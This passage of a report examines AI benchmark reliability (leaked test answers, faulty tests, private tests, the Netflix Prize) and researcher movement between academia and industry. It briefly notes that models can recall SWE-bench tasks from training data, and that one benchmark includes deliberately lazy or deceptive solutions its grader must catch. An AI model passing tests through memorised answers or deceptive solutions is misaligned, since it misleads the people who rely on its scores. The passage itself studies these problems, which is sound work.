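Freiesleben and Zezulka express the use of a benchmark as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with some assumptions A. A company that buys a coding assistant because of its SWE-bench score is inferring that the assistant will work well on the company's own code. This inference assumes, among other things, that the model hadn't seen the answers, that the answers were right, and that the test resembled the company's work.

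The SWE-bench tasks come from popular public projects, which are also used to train language models. To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over as many as 15 turns. All three could recall details of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and repair, down to the line numbers, from the task's identification number alone. In another task, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled while working on the task that a later version of the software had introduced it. This can happen without anyone cheating. But a customer's private code was probably never in the training data, so the advantage disappears when the customer uses the product.

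Faulty tests and leaks together can put the worse model on top. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, of which 82 are faulty, as in OpenAI's audit. The other numbers here are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks solved, of 418 | 340 (81.3%) | 320 (76.6%) |
| Faulty tasks passed, of 82 | 10 | 45 |
| Total, of 500 | 350 (70.0%) | 365 (73.0%) |

Model B saw many of the original fixes in training, so it knows the unstated details that the faulty tests require. It leads by three percentage points overall, although Model A is nearly five points better on the tasks that measure skill. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so a buyer can't correct real scores by counting only the tasks that measure skill.

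Older benchmarks also contain wrong labels. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used software to flag suspicious labels in the test sets of ten widely used collections and asked online workers to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in the ImageNet set they examined. Larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often, apparently because they had learned the labellers' habits. If mislabelled images were only somewhat more common than in ImageNet, the small network ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. A company whose data has more labelling errors could therefore choose the less accurate network by following the published ranking.

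A test whose answers are correct and secret may still measure something other than what its name suggests. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in 2025. According to Branford and Kraft's summary, more than half of the benchmarks used a disputed definition of what they were testing or gave no definition, and almost half offered no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. RealToxicityPrompts, for example, uses a separate program called Perspective to decide whether a model's output is toxic, so the results include Perspective's biases.

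SWE-bench is named for software engineering, but its tasks are repairs to twelve Python projects. The developers who checked SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version, judged that only 45 of the tasks would take a person more than an hour. The score also depends on the scaffold, the program that lets a model search files and run code. OpenAI notes that on another, smaller version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one. A customer whose product uses a different scaffold may see quite different results from the same model.

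Protein research has an academic test that avoids some of these problems. Since 1994, the organisers of CASP have asked teams to predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so the answers can't leak into the training data. The success of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 there in 2020 was good evidence that it would be useful on other proteins, and two of its developers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024.

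### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, released about 100 million film ratings from some 480,000 customers. It offered $1 million to the first team that could predict a withheld set of ratings 10% more accurately than Netflix's own software, an arrangement much like DARPA's.

The score was the root mean squared error, √((1/n) Σ(pᵢ − rᵢ)²), where pᵢ is the predicted rating in stars and rᵢ is the customer's actual rating. Netflix's software scored 0.9525. In September 2009 Netflix gave the prize to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a seven-person team that included researchers from AT&T and Yahoo and had scored 0.8567.

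Netflix never put the full winning system into its product. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained why on the company's blog in 2012. The winner of an interim prize in 2007 had combined 107 algorithms, and Netflix adopted the best two, which together scored about 0.88. Netflix had to adapt even these, because they had been built for 100 million ratings and it had more than five billion, with customers constantly adding more. The engineers also tested some of the later methods and decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the effort of running them in the product.

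Netflix's business had also changed since it began streaming in 2007. People ordering a DVD choose something to watch in a few days, while people streaming want something now and can give up after five minutes. Netflix could also see what streaming viewers watched and whether they finished it, so predicting star ratings mattered less.

The contest supports the claim that methods developed on shared data reach products, since Netflix was still using two of them in 2012. It also shows that the final gains in a score can have little practical value. Most of the improvement came from those two methods, and the rest of the winning system mainly helped to win the contest. Netflix planned a second contest but cancelled it in 2010 after a privacy lawsuit. Researchers at the University of Texas had shown that they could identify some supposedly anonymous customers by comparing their ratings with public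 film reviews.

### Private tests in 2026

Companies have responded to the trouble with public benchmarks partly by writing their own. OpenAI says it reports both external and internal benchmarks with each model release. After dropping SWE-bench Verified, it promised to invest more in privately written tests and cited its own GDPval as an example to follow. Professionals write the GDPval tasks, and trained reviewers grade the answers.

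Ganhotra describes three launches from 2026 in which companies reported results on their own tests. In April, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for GPT-5.4. Its announcement included no competitors' scores and did not describe the tasks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported an internal coding evaluation that compared the model only with its predecessor. In May, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, put results on its own CursorBench at the top of its announcement of Composer 2.5.

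In these announcements, OpenAI and Anthropic both still reported results on a public benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, with notes acknowledging signs that models had memorised some of it. Three launches are too few to show how common private tests have become, and Ganhotra chose them to argue that companies should disclose more. But they do suggest that companies have so far added private tests to academic ones rather than replacing them, at least in what they publish. A private test can be much closer to a company's product and is less likely to leak, but customers can't check it or use it to compare rival products.

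An outside organisation can hold the test instead, but someone has to pay for it. Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, with money from OpenAI. Branford and Kraft recount that Epoch AI and OpenAI kept the funding quiet until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record score on the test. The two organisations had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

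Other test makers now publish part of a test and withhold the rest. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) contains 100 programming tasks that working engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects. Only 24 of the tasks are public. For every task, Pigott checked that the reference solution earned full marks and that the unchanged code earned none. Nearly half of the tasks also come with deliberately lazy or deceptive solutions that the grading program must recognise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

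## How researchers and money move between universities and companies

Denton and colleagues argued that researchers bring their work into commercial products when they change employers. Counting these moves by the affiliations printed on papers misses many of them, because people who join companies often stop publishing.

### Payroll records for 42,000 researchers

Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, avoided this problem by using US Census payroll records. They took authors' names from a database of academic papers, searched for people with those names living within 50 miles of the author's institution, and checked who had been on its payroll within two years of the paper. This identified 63% of the authors. The economists could follow these people's jobs and pay from 2001 to 2021, whether or not they published again.

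They counted people as AI researchers if they had published most often on AI or a neighbouring subject, such as data science. Among those of the 42,000 researchers who were working in a given year, the share in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means almost any employer except a university or college. It includes hospitals, where many of the older researchers who left academia went. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less, from 27% to 32%, which means that many of the researchers in industry in 2019 must have had jobs in which they seldom published.

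Few academics move to industry in any one year, though the share rose from about 2.2% in 2010 to 3.4% in 2021. Among researchers under 40 it rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, while among older researchers it was still only 1.1% in 2021. But if 6.6% of a group left every year and nobody came back, about half would be gone in ten years.

Pay diverged mostly at the top. These are the earnings a researcher needed to be among the best paid in each sector, in 2015 dollars:

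| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% in industry | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Top 1% in universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Top 10% in industry | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Top 10% in universities | $183,500 | $185,700 |

The industry figures leave out unexercised share options and capital gains, so the real gap is wider. Average academic pay fell by 22% after inflation, but Akcigit and colleagues think this is largely because the field grew to include more PhD students and part-time teachers.

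They also found that after 2017 young researchers moved more often to "incumbents", firms with at least 1,000 employees that were at least 20 years old. They link this to the publication of the transformer that year, since large firms had the data and computers to exploit it. Part of the increase may have occurred because Google, founded in 1998, began to count as an incumbent in 2018. That can't account for all of it, because moves to other firms stayed level instead of falling.

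To study how moving to industry affects researchers' work, Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who left for industry with those who moved between universities, because people who change jobs may differ from people who stay. They compared people of the same age and field in the same years, and measured how the gap between the groups changed after the move. Three years after the move, going to industry was associated with 65% fewer papers (β = −1.04) and 530% more patents (β = 1.84), where β is the model's coefficient and e^β − 1 gives the percentage change.

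The estimated 530% increase in patents starts from a low base. Before leaving, these researchers averaged 0.06 patents a year, or one every 17 years. The increase would bring that to about 0.38, or one every two to three years, while their papers would fall from about 2.1 a year to 0.7. The patent estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is compatible with an increase of about 120% to 1,700%, while the equivalent range for papers is a fall of 57% to 71%.

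The comparison includes only people who stayed in their new sector for several years, so it leaves out anyone who joined a company and soon returned to a university. The records also end before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

### Accepted and rejected authors at ICLR

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, traced the careers of about 150,000 people around the world by matching people who had published at 89 computer science conferences with their online professional profiles. Among those with PhDs, the share working in industry three years after graduation rose from 39% for the class of 2005 to 53% for the class of 2020. The share at six large technology firms (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%, while the share in tenure-track posts, which can lead to a permanent professorship, fell from 26% to 15%.

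People who publish on AI are more likely to join the six firms. That might be because the firms want to hire them, or because people who hope to work at Google choose to write about AI. To separate these explanations, Miserocchi and colleagues used the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers.

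Three or four reviewers score each ICLR paper, and a score of 6 means "marginally accept". Papers averaging below 5 are usually rejected and those above 6.5 are usually accepted, but decisions on papers in between are hard to predict. NeurIPS, another leading conference, tested this in 2014 by having two groups judge the same papers. Each group rejected about 60% of the papers that the other accepted.

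Miserocchi and colleagues took each author's first submission to ICLR and excluded anyone already working at one of the six firms. The typical review score was about 6.3 for accepted authors and 4.0 for rejected ones, so the two groups weren't directly comparable. To account for this, they estimated each author's chance of acceptance, p, from the review scores and the author's background, and gave each rejected author a weight of p/(1 − p). A rejected author with an 80% chance of acceptance counts as four people, and one with a 10% chance counts as one-ninth of a person. They adjusted the estimates until the weighted rejected group had the same averages as the accepted group for age, sex, education, earlier jobs and several other characteristics, including the lowest and most common review scores.

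They then compared how far each group's employment at the six firms had changed:

effect = (accepted after − accepted before) − (rejected after − rejected before)

Without the weights, the share working at the six firms rose by about 7.0 percentage points among accepted authors and 4.6 among rejected ones, so the effect was 2.4 points. With the weights, the effect averaged 4.4 points, with a margin of error of almost 3 points. It grew from 2.9 points after one year to 6.7 after three. For students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a PhD), it reached 9.4 points.

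These estimates are based on about 5,700 authors whose careers the economists could follow from five years before the conference to three years after. The accepted papers' average scores were still 0.38 points higher after weighting, so they may have been slightly better papers. The method also depends heavily on the few rejected authors with high scores. When the economists paired authors one to one instead, they got similar but less precise results. Because authors can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, the experiment measures the value of one acceptance rather than the value of publishing compared with not publishing.

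The result is still good evidence that large companies hire partly on the judgement of academic reviewers. If those reviewers favour record scores on familiar benchmarks, as Koch and Peterson argue, companies are indirectly selecting people who are good at achieving such scores.

Companies also pay to meet these authors. Sponsoring ICLR costs between $5,000 and $100,000 and includes a stand at the conference. Students and postdocs with accepted papers were about 10 percentage points more likely to work for a sponsor within three years, mainly because the six firms sponsor the conference nearly every year. Among smaller sponsors, the effect was about one percentage point and soon faded.

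Acceptance made male students and postdocs more likely to join the six firms, but no more likely to get a tenure-track post. For women, it raised the chance of a tenure-track post by about 7 percentage points within two years and had no lasting effect on employment at the six firms.

### Research output after a move

Miserocchi and colleagues also compared people who joined the six firms with people who took tenure-track posts. Five years later, those at the firms were publishing 57% fewer papers relative to the other group. The fall was 46% for AI papers and 65% for papers in other areas of computer science. From this, the researchers estimate that about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 others go unwritten or unpublished each year. They treat the total with caution because the people who joined firms had been increasing their output unusually fast before they moved. If these people were trying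 to attract offers, their output might have fallen anyway.

The decline was smallest in language research and larger in databases, security and robotics. Miserocchi and colleagues worry that the decline leaves fewer independent people to check whether commercial systems are safe.

Evidence is mixed on how influential researchers' remaining papers are after a move to industry. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues paired each researcher who moved with a similar one who stayed in a university, and gave the one who stayed an imaginary moving date. Those who moved initially rose by about eight percentage points in the yearly ranking by citations, then lost about 0.7 points a year. At that rate, the gain would disappear in a little over ten years. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by Jurowetzki, Hain and two other colleagues,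 found that work tended to become less novel and less influential after a move. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people at the six firms became more likely to write a highly cited AI paper, but less likely to write anything that others cited.

These findings are easier to reconcile if companies publish selectively. A firm that releases only its most striking work will have fewer papers and a higher proportion of successes. Citations can't measure the quality of unpublished work, which may be what ends up in products.

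### Why the shares differ

The latest figures show a smaller share of new AI PhDs going into industry, contrary to the long-term trend. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on AI, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that all the growth went to academia. In 2024, 62.75% of new graduates went into industry and 31.59% into academia. Industry's share peaked at 77% in 2022, according to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia* (2026), a summary of the report.

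According to the report's highlights, the "share" going to industry stayed flat, but that is impossible if all the growth went elsewhere. The number probably stayed flat instead. If there were 100 graduates in 2022, 77 went to industry. Two years later there would have been 122, and 62.75% of 122 is again about 77. Companies were therefore hiring about as many new PhDs as before, while universities took on more.

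Shares from different studies look contradictory until one checks who is in them:

| Source | Who is counted | Share in industry |
|---|---|---|
| Akcigit and colleagues | People in the US who have published mainly on AI, including those who no longer publish | 68% in 2019 |
| Stanford HAI | New AI PhDs in the US and Canada | 62.75% in 2024 |
| Miserocchi and colleagues | Computer science authors worldwide, three years after their PhDs | 53% of 2020 graduates |
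| Jurowetzki and colleagues | Authors of AI papers whose publications span at least five years | 11% at some point in their careers |

The last figure is so low mainly because of the five-year rule. Someone who publishes three papers during a PhD and then joins Amazon may never be counted, while a professor who publishes for decades certainly will be. Akcigit and colleagues count both, so their figure is the better guide to where people trained in AI research work. The 11% figure is closer to describing who writes the literature.

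### Who leaves, and why

Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers working on deep learning were about 76% more likely than others to move to industry in a given year. The difference shrank to about 19% once they accounted for how often researchers' papers were cited. Companies therefore seem to have wanted influential researchers, many of whom happened to work on deep learning. In the same study, a quarter of job moves by AI researchers at the five highest-ranked universities were to industry.

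Pay is the reason people mention most for researchers' moves to companies. In *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science*, an essay in *Nature*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) urge scientific institutions to build collaborative teams with a public mission instead of competing for star researchers with enormous salaries. They write that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on building AI in 2025 and expected to spend $650 billion in 2026. Universities can't outbid companies on that scale. Akcigit and colleagues counted about 34,000 AI researchers in the United States around 2020. Paying them all the $1.94 million that marked the top 1% in industry would have cost about $66 billion.

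The version of *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* on Schneier on Security reports that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. It credits a 2025 paper using nearly seven million publications, which appears to be *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*. The figure comes from a statistical model and compares two extremes. If the average veteran had a 0.05% chance of leaving, for example, the highly cited younger researcher would have a 5% chance. In the payroll records, the difference between everyone under 40 and everyone older is about sixfold.

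Salary is hard to separate from the other attractions of working at a company. Jurowetzki and colleagues had no pay data, and they point out that companies also offer computing power and large datasets that universities can't match. Some researchers leave to start a company rather than join one. Akcigit and colleagues mention Douglas Hanley, a former student of one of them, who recently gave up a tenured post at the University of Pittsburgh to found an AI start-up.

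In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018. Students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. Gofman and Jin favor the explanation that the students had learned less about AI. A professor who joins Google may therefore help research reach Google's products sooner, while less research reaches the market through start-ups founded by the professor's students.

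### Joint posts

A researcher can hold a joint post, working for a university and a company at the same time, as many well-known AI researchers have done.

Joint posts at universities and companies have been controversial since at least 2018, when Facebook promoted them as "dual affiliation". Yann LeCun, who worked for both Facebook and New York University, argued that both sides gain from sharing researchers because some ideas develop best in a university and others in a company with many engineers. Benjamin Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros objected in a blog post, *You Cannot Serve Two Masters*. They doubted that professors could divide their attention so neatly, and thought that students and universities would suffer if a professor spent four days a week at a company.

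Payroll records give a rough idea of how common second jobs are. Akcigit and colleagues found that 9.9% of academic AI researchers had a second job outside universities in 2001–2016, and 11.5% in 2017–2021. The second job's share of their income rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Among scientists in general, neither figure changed much.

These figures cover any second employer, not only AI companies, and they leave out most consulting, which US firms report on different tax forms. They also miss the posts that caused the argument, because Akcigit and colleagues assign each person to the job that pays more. A professor who earns most of their income from Facebook therefore counts as an industry researcher, even if they still teach and supervise students. Some of the apparent departures from universities may be joint posts or periods of leave.

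### Company money and joint papers

Companies also fund research by people they don't employ. For *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and nonprofit funders supported about 51% of papers between 2018 and 2022, five times as many as companies did.

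The true share for companies is probably higher, because authors don't always acknowledge their funders and the database lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. About 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company money may have improved the research, but companies may also have picked researchers who were already successful.

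*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) examined 20,549 papers from two general AI conferences between 2010 and 2023 and classed 1,919, or 9%, as collaborations between companies and academic institutions. The share rose from about 2018, peaked around 2020 or 2021 and then fell. Academics led most of the joint papers. The most frequent industrial partners were Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing and the Chinese company Alibaba, and eight of the ten most frequent academic partners were Chinese.

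This method counts a paper as a collaboration if it lists at least one academic and one company affiliation. Some papers may meet that condition through a single author, such as a professor with a joint post or a PhD student who lists both their university and the company where they did an internship.

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five conferences. They found that the share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. The papers companies still publish are about as well documented as academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies now mostly publish work that is academic in character and keep back the work closest to their products.

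Company funding, joint papers and company authorship all peaked at about the same time and then declined as a share of conference papers. But the conferences were growing quickly, so the amount of contact between companies and universities may not have fallen.

Working with companies may change how academics do research. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared about 9,000 papers that had published code. Teams with both academic and company authors were closer to company teams in the questions they chose and how they worked, and their papers and code attracted more attention. Purely academic teams worked differently and still wrote most of the papers. The comparison can't show that companies changed the academics they worked with, because academics who already liked the industrial way of working may have sought company partners.

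### Returns to universities

Jurowetzki and colleagues noticed a smaller but still considerable flow from companies back to universities. Akcigit and colleagues report that about 70% of researchers who left a university were still in industry within five years, which suggests that many of the rest had gone back.

Miserocchi and colleagues give the share of people who changed sector from one year to the next. Multiplying each share by the number of yearly observations behind it gives the approximate number of moves in their data:

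| Move | Share moving each year | Approximate moves |
|---|---|---|
| Universities to any company | 5.9% | 27,700 |
| Universities to the six large firms | 0.6% | 3,000 |
| Other companies to universities | 1.7% | 11,300 |
| The six large firms to universities | 0.6% | 600 |

The first row includes the second. For every 100 people who left a university for a company, about 43 went the other way, though some of those 43 may never have worked at a university before. The table leaves out first jobs after graduation, more than half of which were in industry, so the net movement towards companies is larger than the table shows.

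Denton and colleagues wrote that researchers move between universities and companies, which is more accurate than the common image of a one-way pipeline. Researchers who leave universities take academic methods with them, and those who return can bring industrial methods back. But nearly all the people moving into universities came from outside the six large firms. Those six hired about five people from universities for every one who left them for a university, so academics have relatively few colleagues who have worked with the largest collections of proprietary data.

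## What researchers carry with them when they move

Companies can read the same papers as everyone else, so it isn't obvious that they need to hire the people who wrote them.

### Skill that papers leave out

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, and laboratories elsewhere tried to copy it. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed physicists in Britain and North America and found nobody who had built a working copy from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone who had worked there.

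They had picked up tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have but don't, or can't, write down. Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A laser's circuit diagram shows that a lead joins the capacitor to the top electrode, but not how long the lead may be. The capacitor is heavy, so people working from the diagram put it on the bench. That made the lead too long, and its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, kept the laser from firing. Visitors had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor near the electrode, and they built one too.

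Dataset makers have had similar trouble, including the team that rebuilt ImageNet from its published procedure. Their mistakes are harder to notice than a laser that doesn't work. Collins could tell that a laser worked because its beam made the wall smoke, but a network can still be trained on a badly filtered dataset.

Two findings from the 1974 study are reasons not to overstate the importance of job moves. Only four of the twelve transfers that Collins mapped involved anyone moving for a long period, so a few visits and calls were often enough. Experts also passed on mistaken beliefs along with their skill. One source laboratory gave the impression that its electrodes needed very precise machining, which another laboratory tried and failed to do. An American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail instead, with complete success.

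### Patents before and after a move

Economists who study "learning by hiring" look for signs of tacit knowledge in patent citations. If a company cites an inventor's old patents more often after hiring the inventor, the inventor probably brought some knowledge along. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, matched each recruit's earlier patents with similar patents by other people and compared how often the hiring firm cited each group before and after the move.

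Singh and Agrawal found that hiring an inventor raised a firm's citations to the inventor's earlier patents by about 202%, or 219% in the published version (2011). They attribute almost half of the increase to recruits building on their own earlier work. A firm that would otherwise have cited an inventor's patents ten times would cite them about thirty times after hiring the inventor, with close to ten of the twenty extra citations coming from the inventor and the rest from colleagues. The total increase therefore overstates how much colleagues learned from the recruit.

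Knowledge can also flow back to the employer that someone leaves. In *Should auld acquaintance be forgot*, Corredoira and Rosenkopf found that semiconductor companies that lose an employee go on to draw more on the new employer's inventions. A university could gain in the same way from former staff, if their companies let them discuss their work.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2012), in *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space*, looked at moves between universities. They followed 9,483 leading researchers in the life sciences, of whom 2,894 moved at least fifty miles. They paired each article or patent from before a move with a similar one by somebody who stayed, then compared citations from people near the old and new workplaces. These are the changes in citations per year:

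| Who cited what | Near the old university | Near the new university |
|---|---|---|
| Articles citing the scientist's articles | +0.026 (no clear change) | +0.069 |
| Patents citing the scientist's articles | −0.026 | +0.007 (no clear change) |
| Patents citing the scientist's patents | −0.121 | +0.041 |

Most of the patent citations came from companies. When a scientist left a university, nearby inventors used the scientist's work less, which suggests that the scientist's presence had helped them. But inventors near the new university did not clearly start using the scientist's articles, which they should have done if the knowledge had simply moved with the scientist.

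The study left out everyone who moved into industry, the case most relevant to this report. It found that researchers near a scientist's new university began citing the scientist's articles more often two years before the move. Some universities were apparently recruiting people whose ideas they already used, and a company might do the same.

### From Toronto to Google

Google seems to have acquired AlexNet's methods by hiring the researchers who developed them. Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever joined the company in 2013, when it bought their start-up. They had trained one large network to sort labelled photographs into a fixed list of categories, and had made extra training examples by altering the photographs. AlexNet's program cut a random 224 × 224 pixel square from each 256 × 256 picture and sometimes mirrored it. By the researchers' count, 32 × 32 positions and two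 orientations gave 2,048 versions of every photograph, although most were nearly identical.

In June 2013 Chuck Rosenberg of Google's image search team described on the company's research blog how the method had reached its photo search. The new networks had about twice the average precision of earlier methods on Google's own test set. Like ImageNet, the product sorted pictures into a fixed list of categories, but Google used around 2,000 categories instead of ImageNet's 1,000 and chose them partly from labels popular in users' albums.

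According to Rosenberg, Google's engineers first built and tested networks like AlexNet with the company's own software. Google acquired the rights to the technology after seeing the results, and the product came out a little over six months after the work began. Google could therefore reproduce the method from the published research without buying the start-up, though the purchase may have brought speed, legal rights and the researchers' future work.

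A 2015 paper by Hinton and two Google colleagues, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, is better evidence that one of the three applied the approach to company data. It describes experiments on JFT, a private Google collection of 100 million photographs with 15,000 labels. JFT was far larger than ImageNet, but the researchers still trained networks to assign labels from a fixed list.

### From ImageNet labels to Tesla's cars

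Andrej Karpathy did his doctorate at Stanford with Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project. In 2014 he wanted to know how well a person could do in the ImageNet contest, so he labelled 1,500 test photographs himself. His error rate was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet, that year's winning network. He then sorted the mistakes by type. About 37% of his errors came from fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and another 24% from not realising that the right category existed.

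Karpathy ran AI at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. In talks he described a "data engine", a loop for improving the networks that interpret the cars' camera images. The team finds a case the network gets wrong, asks customers' cars to send back similar scenes, has people label them, retrains the network and installs it in the cars. At a Tesla event in 2019, his example was a bicycle on a rack on the back of a car. The network detected a car and a bicycle, although for driving purposes there was only a car. Annotators therefore labelled the two as one object, and the team collected more such scenes.

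In both Tesla's loop and Karpathy's ImageNet exercise, someone looks at individual failures, groups them and asks whether the label or the network is at fault. Karpathy may have learned to study errors at Stanford, but by his own account he came to spend most of his effort on data only after leaving. In a 2018 talk, he showed that he had lost sleep mostly over models during his doctorate and mostly over datasets at Tesla. Researchers using university benchmarks had learned to keep the dataset fixed and change the network, whereas Tesla's loop changes the dataset in every cycle.

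Karpathy moved again in May 2026, joining Anthropic's pretraining team, according to the Chinese technology publication TMTPost (2026). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model.

### From Munich to Black Forest Labs

Robin Rombach, Andreas Blattmann and three colleagues, most of them at the University of Munich, published latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, in December 2021. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture in small steps, which is slow if every step processes every pixel. Latent diffusion is faster because the model works on a compressed version of the picture and expands the result at the end. In Stable Diffusion, an image of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 numbers, becomes a grid of 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer.

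Rombach and Blattmann went on to work for Stability AI, and a paper they published there in 2023 shows that they brought a data practice with them as well as the method. To build a video generator, their team started with 580 million captioned clips and scored each one for caption accuracy, visual appeal, amount of motion and amount of on-screen text. They removed different shares of the lowest-scoring clips, trained a model on each remaining set and asked people which model's output they preferred. They ended up keeping about 152 million clips.

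LAION had used the first two kinds of score on its photographs, and the Munich group had trained on LAION's data. LAION's volunteers were already using one model to select another's training examples from a public image collection, and the researchers carried that practice to a private video collection. Of the three career histories, this one has the clearest evidence of a data practice moving with people, because the same names appear on papers from before and after the move.

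In 2024 Rombach, Blattmann and two of their co-authors from Munich founded Black Forest Labs. The company released an image generator called FLUX.1 that August, about five months after Rombach left Stability AI. Building a competing model so quickly suggests that the group brought a good deal of skill with it. The company did not describe FLUX.1's training data, so outsiders can't check whether it used the same filters.

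### Vision papers in surveillance patents

Patents also offer a way to trace research into industry without tracking anyone's career. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) gathered more than 19,000 papers from the leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. They first read 100 papers and 100 patents closely, and judged that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents dealt with data about people, including their homes and streets. From this reading they listed 57 words and phrases, and classed any patent containing at least one as a surveillance patent.

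Of the 664 papers from the 1990s that were cited by patents, 50% were cited by at least one surveillance patent. For the 2010s, the share was 79% of 2,327 papers. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents therefore rose more than fivefold, from about 330 to about 1,840. Most of the increase came from the total number of papers cited by patents, which grew by a factor of 3.5, while the surveillance share grew by a factor of 1.6.

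The word list makes the percentages hard to interpret. It includes "prison", "surveillance" and "facial recognition", but also "hand", "man", "office" and "recommend", so a patent on a robot hand that packs boxes could count. Kalluri and colleagues guarded against this by inspecting ten patents for every word and dropping unreliable words such as "store", which often referred to computer memory. But ten is a small sample. If a word is misleading in a fifth of patents, there is still about an 11% chance that all ten would be good examples (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

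A paper is also more likely to be counted if more patents cite it. Suppose half of all patents contain a listed word for reasons unrelated to surveillance. A paper cited by one patent would then have a 50% chance of being classed with surveillance, and a paper cited by k patents would have a chance of 1 − 0.5ᵏ, or 87.5% for three. The share could therefore rise because more patents cite each paper, even if the purposes of the patents stay the same. But papers from the 1990s have had more time to be cited by patents, which would push the comparison the other way.

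CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported a much lower figure. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, it found that under 10% of computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019 were relevant to visual surveillance. CSET counted papers on particular tasks, such as face recognition and crowd counting, whereas Kalluri and colleagues counted what later patents mentioned. Both figures can be right, because inventors may use a general method for surveillance even if the paper that introduced it never discussed that use.

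Over 99% of the links between papers and patents in the database are real, although it misses about 22% of the real ones. But a citation only shows that an applicant or a patent examiner thought the paper was relevant. Companies patent many things they never sell, and a citation doesn't show whether the inventor took a dataset, a network design or just some background from the paper, or whether any researcher moved.

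The close reading is more useful than the count for understanding data practices. One paper defined "objects" to include human body parts as well as things, and one patent referred to "objects such as people and vehicles". Vision datasets commonly list "person" as a label alongside "car" and "chair". Here, this convention appears in both research papers and patents, and an engineer could have picked it up from a dataset's label list without meeting anyone who made the dataset.

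The study appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*. Nature's press release (2025) repeats the fivefold rise and the figures from the close reading. According to Trinity College Dublin, where one of the lead researchers works, Microsoft tops the list of institutions for such research, followed by Carnegie Mellon University and MIT, so some of this research originated at a company.

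### Neglected data work in deployed systems

Researchers may also bring habits they would rather not pass on. In 2021 Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google Research published interviews with 53 people building AI in India, Africa and the United States for uses such as health care, farming and lending. The paper's title quotes one of the interviewees: "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work". The computer vision papers that Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton examined show the same preference.

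Sambasivan and colleagues looked for data cascades, in which an early problem with data causes growing trouble later, often after a system is in use. Of the people they interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one. Common causes were poor documentation, too little knowledge of the subject, and physical conditions missing from the training data. For instance, dust, shadows or fingerprints could spoil the predictions of a model trained on clean images.

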